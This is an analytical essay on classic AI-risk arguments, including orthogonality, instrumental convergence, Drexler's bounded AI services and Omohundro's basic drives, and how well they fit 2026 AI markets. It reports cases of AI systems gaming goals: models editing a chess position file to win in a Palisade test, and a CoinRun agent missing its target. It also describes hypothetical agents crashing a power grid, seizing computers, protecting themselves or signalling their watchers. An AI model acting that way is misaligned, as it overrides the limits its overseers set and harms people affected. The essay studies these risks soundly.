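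The boldest claim treats an AI's goal as if it were picked at random from all possible goals. There are an enormous number of these, and people could survive alongside only a tiny fraction of them, so a goal picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe. Cooper quotes Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asking why anyone should expect an AI's goal to be one of the few safe ones without a specific reason.

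Developers do give such a reason, because they aim at the target. A commenter on the essay borrows a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel: people could in principle build cars to serve any goal, but we can infer almost nothing from that about the cars on the road. Developers can still miss, though, as they did with the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. How often they miss depends on training methods, and we can't infer it from the size of the space of goals or from developers' good intentions.

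Cooper lists several ways intelligence and acceptable goals could be connected. A machine might be unable to model social behaviour well without a real sense of social responsibility. Or alien minds might be so hard to design from scratch that people first reach advanced AI by copying brains or simulating evolution, which would produce motives like those of animals. Some of the possibilities are less comforting, such as a totally nonhuman set of motives being much easier to build. Cooper gives no probabilities for these, and the list is best read as reasons not to be confident.

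Commentators disagree about whether Bostrom confused possibility with probability. In *Superintelligence* he repeats that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build, and suggests that without a special effort the first superintelligence may have one, such as calculating the decimals of pi. One critic calls this a fallacy. A defender replies that Bostrom relies on a separate premise, that simple goals are easier to build, and the text supports this reading. But the premise looks weaker than it did in 2014, because developers now train models on human writing, which contains many examples of people helping one another and hardly any of a mind devoted to calculating pi. With these methods, an aim is harder to instil if suitable examples are scarce.

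### What the thesis was for

Defenders of the thesis can reply to Cooper that they never meant it to predict anything. In a note on his paper, Armstrong says he was arguing against the instinctive belief that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. He wrote mainly for philosophers, not programmers, and would consider the paper a success if it made people argue for this belief instead of assuming it.

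Critics also sometimes overlook parts of Yudkowsky's case for concern. He combines the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence and the possibility that an AI's abilities will grow very quickly, and concludes that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. A commenter on Cooper's essay objected that these premises don't show that the problem is hard or that a bad outcome is likely. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky starts giving further reasons why the problem might be hard immediately after this argument.

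This answer seems right about what the thesis was for, but Cooper argues that the thesis, understood this way, is so weak that it has almost no practical relevance. This is slightly overstated, because the thesis is relevant to anyone who would build a superintelligence and trust it to become good. It has little relevance to a developer who already accepts that giving a system good goals takes work and wants to know how likely that work is to succeed.

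### Szabo's argument from the market

Most of the arguments so far concern a superintelligence that is one agent with one goal. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital money, argued in 2011 that even if such a general intelligence existed, specialised machines would "soundly beat it in the marketplace". He reasoned that a modern economy depends on extreme specialisation, and that computers had taken over human mental work one piece at a time, starting with arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting. Each piece went through its own period of rapid growth, and Szabo expected this pattern to continue.

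He also doubted that machines could learn much about the real world. In his experience, learning programs needed an accurate simulation to practise in. He estimated that John Koza had found about 20 useful inventions in about 20 years of work on genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by mutation and selection. Most involved electronic circuits, which are easy to simulate. He thought written knowledge didn't help, because an encyclopedia was nearly meaningless to a computer.

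That obstacle has largely gone, because language models learn from encyclopedias and many other texts by predicting text, without a simulation of the world. Customers evidently want general models. In 2026 the leading AI companies mainly sell access to them, by subscription or by the amount of text processed, and one model can translate a letter, draft a contract and write a program.

Szabo is still right about many individual tasks. A calculator does sums faster, more cheaply and more reliably than a language model. But a buyer also has to count the cost of developing a specialised program. Suppose one costs £20,000 to develop and 1p each time it runs, while a general model costs 10p per use and needs no development. At a saving of 9p per use, the program pays for itself after about 222,000 uses. It would therefore suit a bank that checks millions of payments, but an office that needs one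 lease summarised should use the model.

If a general model can write the program and reduces the development cost to £200, the specialised program pays for itself after about 2,200 uses. General models may therefore increase the number of specialised programs while remaining in use themselves. They now often write the specialised programs that Szabo treated as their rivals.

### Drexler's services

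In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts that AI could surpass people in every field but denies that this requires a superintelligent agent. He proposes that "comprehensive AI services" could provide the same ability. Each service does a task of limited scope and duration, such as translating a book or designing an engine. Together the services could do everything people want done, including developing new services.

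On this account, AI improves AI without any program rewriting itself. Researchers automate one part of their work after another, such as testing a design or searching for a better training method, and each improvement speeds up the rest. The systems that do this research are separate from the products customers use, so a translation program, for example, doesn't need to be able to build translation programs.

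Translation is Drexler's main example of a task that could use superhuman knowledge safely. A program would translate a chemistry textbook better if it understood chemistry, and a novel better if it understood psychology and history. But it would still only turn one text into another. Training that rewarded both quality and efficiency would tend to remove any computation that didn't improve the translation.

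He then uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against the fear of instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, then even a very intelligent system can have a goal that ends when the sentence is translated. Such a system would gain nothing from protecting itself for years or acquiring factories.

The agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips keeps checking the count only because its goal doesn't penalize checking, so it isn't a real counterexample. Drexler's tasks have to be finished without using too many resources or too much time. Suppose a correct count is worth 1 and each check subtracts 0.001. The agent makes a check that would raise its probability of being right from 0.99 to 0.999, because the gain of 0.009 is larger than the penalty. It stops there if the next check would raise the probability only to 0.9999, because that gain of 0.0009 is smaller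 than the penalty.

However, the price has to cover everything that matters. An agent that pays only for its own computing time could save money by taking over someone else's computer. Writing limits into a task may be much easier than writing all human values into a utility function, but designers can still get the limits wrong.

Drexler doesn't claim that services would be safe in general. One of his examples is a system with full internet access and the objective of maximizing the money in certain accounts. It might bet that a share price would fall, then crash a power grid to bring the price down. He sees no sharp line between safe services and dangerous agents, and he expects people to build general agents unless someone actively prevents it, because so many people want to build them. Advanced services would make such agents easier to build.

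The AI market of 2026 fits part of his account. Companies sell AI as a service, most of a model's learning happens before customers use it, and an ordinary request ends when the model answers. Language models also write code for research into their successors. But two other features fit less well.

Drexler expected systems made from many specialised components, but a few broad models supply a great many AI services. This affects safety as well as efficiency. Drexler wants some systems to propose answers and others to look for faults in them, and he argues that deceptive cooperation becomes harder as the systems become more numerous and varied. If the proposer and the critic are copies of one model, they share the same training and may share the same faults. A customer can use a critic from another company, but that model has probably learned from much of the same text.

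The other is that companies sell agents, which can plan, use software and work on a project for hours. Drexler thought agents with open-ended goals would offer little that services couldn't. Customers clearly value being able to hand over a long project, but most such projects have an end and a budget, so they are still bounded tasks, whereas keeping a company profitable indefinitely would not be. The same model could be given either instruction, so whether the task is bounded depends on what the customer asks for.

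### How fast the cost of generality rises

Millidge argued that systems give up efficiency to become more flexible, but he didn't claim to know how much a highly capable system must give up for each increase in generality. Depending on the amount, he thinks there might be one fully general AI, several general ones, or a very large number of small, highly specialised systems.

A simple model shows why the rate matters. Suppose a system that does one kind of task needs 1 unit of resources, and a system that does n kinds needs nᵃ units. For 100 kinds of task, separate systems need 100 units in total. If a is 0.5 because the tasks share a lot of knowledge, one general system needs only 10. If a is 1.2 because learning one task interferes with learning others, the general system needs about 251.

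Research that Drexler describes suggests that sharing one network across tasks can be very effective. Google trained a single network to translate between 12 pairs of languages with 278 million weights, no more than a network for one pair. Its translations were somewhat worse than those of the best single-pair networks, but reasonably close.

Another Google design, called a mixture of experts, reduces the computation that unneeded knowledge adds to a task. It divides part of the network into many sections and uses only a few of them for each input. This increased the capacity of some networks more than a thousandfold with only a small loss of computational efficiency. Many large language models with public designs now use this approach. A model can therefore store a great deal about metallurgy without using most of it to answer a question about prime numbers.

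In 2026 the market looks most like Millidge's middle possibility, with several companies offering general models alongside many specialised programs. The companies also sell smaller, cheaper models for easier work, as one would expect if generality requires significant but moderate extra resources. This evidence comes from work with text, code and images, where examples are plentiful. The extra resources needed could grow faster in fields such as robotics, where each new kind of task may need new physical data, or at levels of ability that no system has reached.

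The number of independently developed systems affects how much harm a bad goal could do. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of having a hostile goal. If the world relies on ten copies of one system, there is a 1% chance that all ten are hostile. If it relies on ten independently developed systems, the chance that at least one is hostile is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, but the chance that all ten are is one in 10²⁰. Independent systems are safer if nine friendly ones can contain a hostile one, but more dangerous if a single hostile one can do irreparable damage.

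### Whether a chess program could develop drives

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in a 2008 paper that many kinds of goal-seeking AI would develop "basic drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. He thought even a chess program could become dangerous if its designers weren't careful. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis builds on Omohundro's work.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), an essay from a research project at Utrecht University, calls this a major mistake. It first denies that existing AIs have goals. It argues that a chess program follows a procedure that people wrote, through a set of possibilities that people defined, and that the goal of winning belongs to those people. But the essay accepts talking as if programs had goals, because designers find it useful, and its main argument does not depend on denying that they do.

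That argument is about the search space, the set of possibilities a program examines. For a chess program, these are sequences of legal moves. "Winning" is defined only for positions on the board, so the program can't consider buying a faster processor or threatening its opponent. With a million times as much computing power, it would only examine more sequences of moves. The argument applies whether the program uses rules, neural networks or simulated evolution, because these are different ways of finding good strategies in the same space.

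This is convincing for ordinary chess programs. A commenter on Cooper's essay makes the same observation about AlphaZero, which uses all the processing power it gets but never tries to get more. The algorithm also limits the goal in these programs, because one that searches only chess positions can't have the goal of making paperclips, however fast it runs.

The Utrecht essay concedes that a program with a wider search space could find the tactics Omohundro describes. The author says that if someone taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people, nobody should be surprised when it kills its opponent. But the author thinks such an example begs the question, because the designers would have put the dangerous actions into the search space themselves.

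But designers have good reasons to widen the search space. An agent that runs a factory must be able to consider buying machines, hiring people and preventing power cuts. Even an agent that only operates a computer has 10¹⁰⁰ possible commands if it writes commands of 20 symbols and chooses each symbol from a vocabulary of 100,000. No designer could look through them all and remove the harmful ones.

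A test from early 2025 shows the difference in chess itself. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI, told several language models to beat a powerful chess program and let them type commands on the computer running the game. Some of them, including OpenAI's o1-preview, edited the file that recorded the position so that they were winning. A chess program can only choose moves, but these models could also change files, which gave them another way to win. The test doesn't show that the models wanted to survive or gain power, and they may simply have learned to finish whatever task they were given. It does show that an agent told to win at chess may act outside the game to do so if it can.

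Restricting a system to a narrow set of actions may not contain it if it knows about the wider world. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a far more intelligent Go program that works out that people are watching the board and arranges its stones to send them messages. All its moves would be legal, but it would choose them for their effects outside the game. Current Go programs can't do this because their world models contain only the board.

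So the Utrecht argument doesn't carry over to agents that plan across many tasks. An agent has a reason to protect itself if some of its actions affect whether it survives, its world model predicts this, and its goal gives it enough to do later to justify the effort. A chess program lacks the necessary actions and knowledge. A superhuman translator might have the knowledge but nothing to do after the current sentence. An agent whose goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible would meet all three conditions. Its work would be broad even though its goal is as narrow as winning at chess.

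### If superintelligences can differ in values

Taylor's obliqueness thesis holds that goals tend to change as intelligence grows but don't all become the same. In a comment on her essay, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI, disagreed that this makes the choice of an AI's first goal less important. He thought alignment was as important as ever if mature superintelligences can have different values and only some of those values are ones we hold or should hold.

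His conclusion follows because people could still influence which values a superintelligence ended up with. If every superintelligence came to want the same thing, developers could affect when it appeared but not what it finally wanted. Land expects roughly this, and Dai remarked that on Land's view alignment doesn't matter and people should simply increase intelligence. If superintelligences can end up with different values, the starting point may help determine which values they reach. Alignment would then be harder than if goals never changed, because developers would have to choose a goal that developed well, not just one that was good at the beginning.

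Dai also noted that Yudkowsky had anticipated complications of this kind with "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal to give an AI the aims people would have if they knew more and had thought longer. On this view, a change in values isn't necessarily a loss. If someone stops wanting revenge after learning that the accused is innocent, their new wish better serves what they cared about.

Dai then asked whether Taylor had a more troubling possibility in mind, that our real values are the ones we have now and nobody can build or become a superintelligence that shares them. In that case, people would have to choose between alignment and superintelligence. Anyone who cared most about present human values would have a strong reason not to build such a mind, or to stop increasing its intelligence before those values were lost. Someone who agreed with Land that intelligence is valuable in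 itself might accept losing them. But a commenter in another discussion of Land's ideas pointed out that intelligence can grow in endlessly many directions, even within mathematics. Wanting more intelligence therefore wouldn't settle what kind of future to make.

The choice would be less stark if some human values could survive. The wish to avoid pain might need little change to fit a new picture of the world, while a wish based on a mistaken idea of personal identity might not last. A superintelligence that kept most of what people care about would then be much better by their standards than one that kept nothing, so people would still have good reason to work on making the first kind.

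Drexler's services offer another way to avoid the choice. If superintelligent systems only did bounded tasks, they wouldn't need to share human values, because people would decide what to ask for. People could get a cure for a disease without creating a mind that cared about patients. But people would have to judge proposals they might not fully understand, and good advice could change what they wanted. If they used the services to make themselves far more intelligent, they would face Dai's choice again, this time about their own minds.
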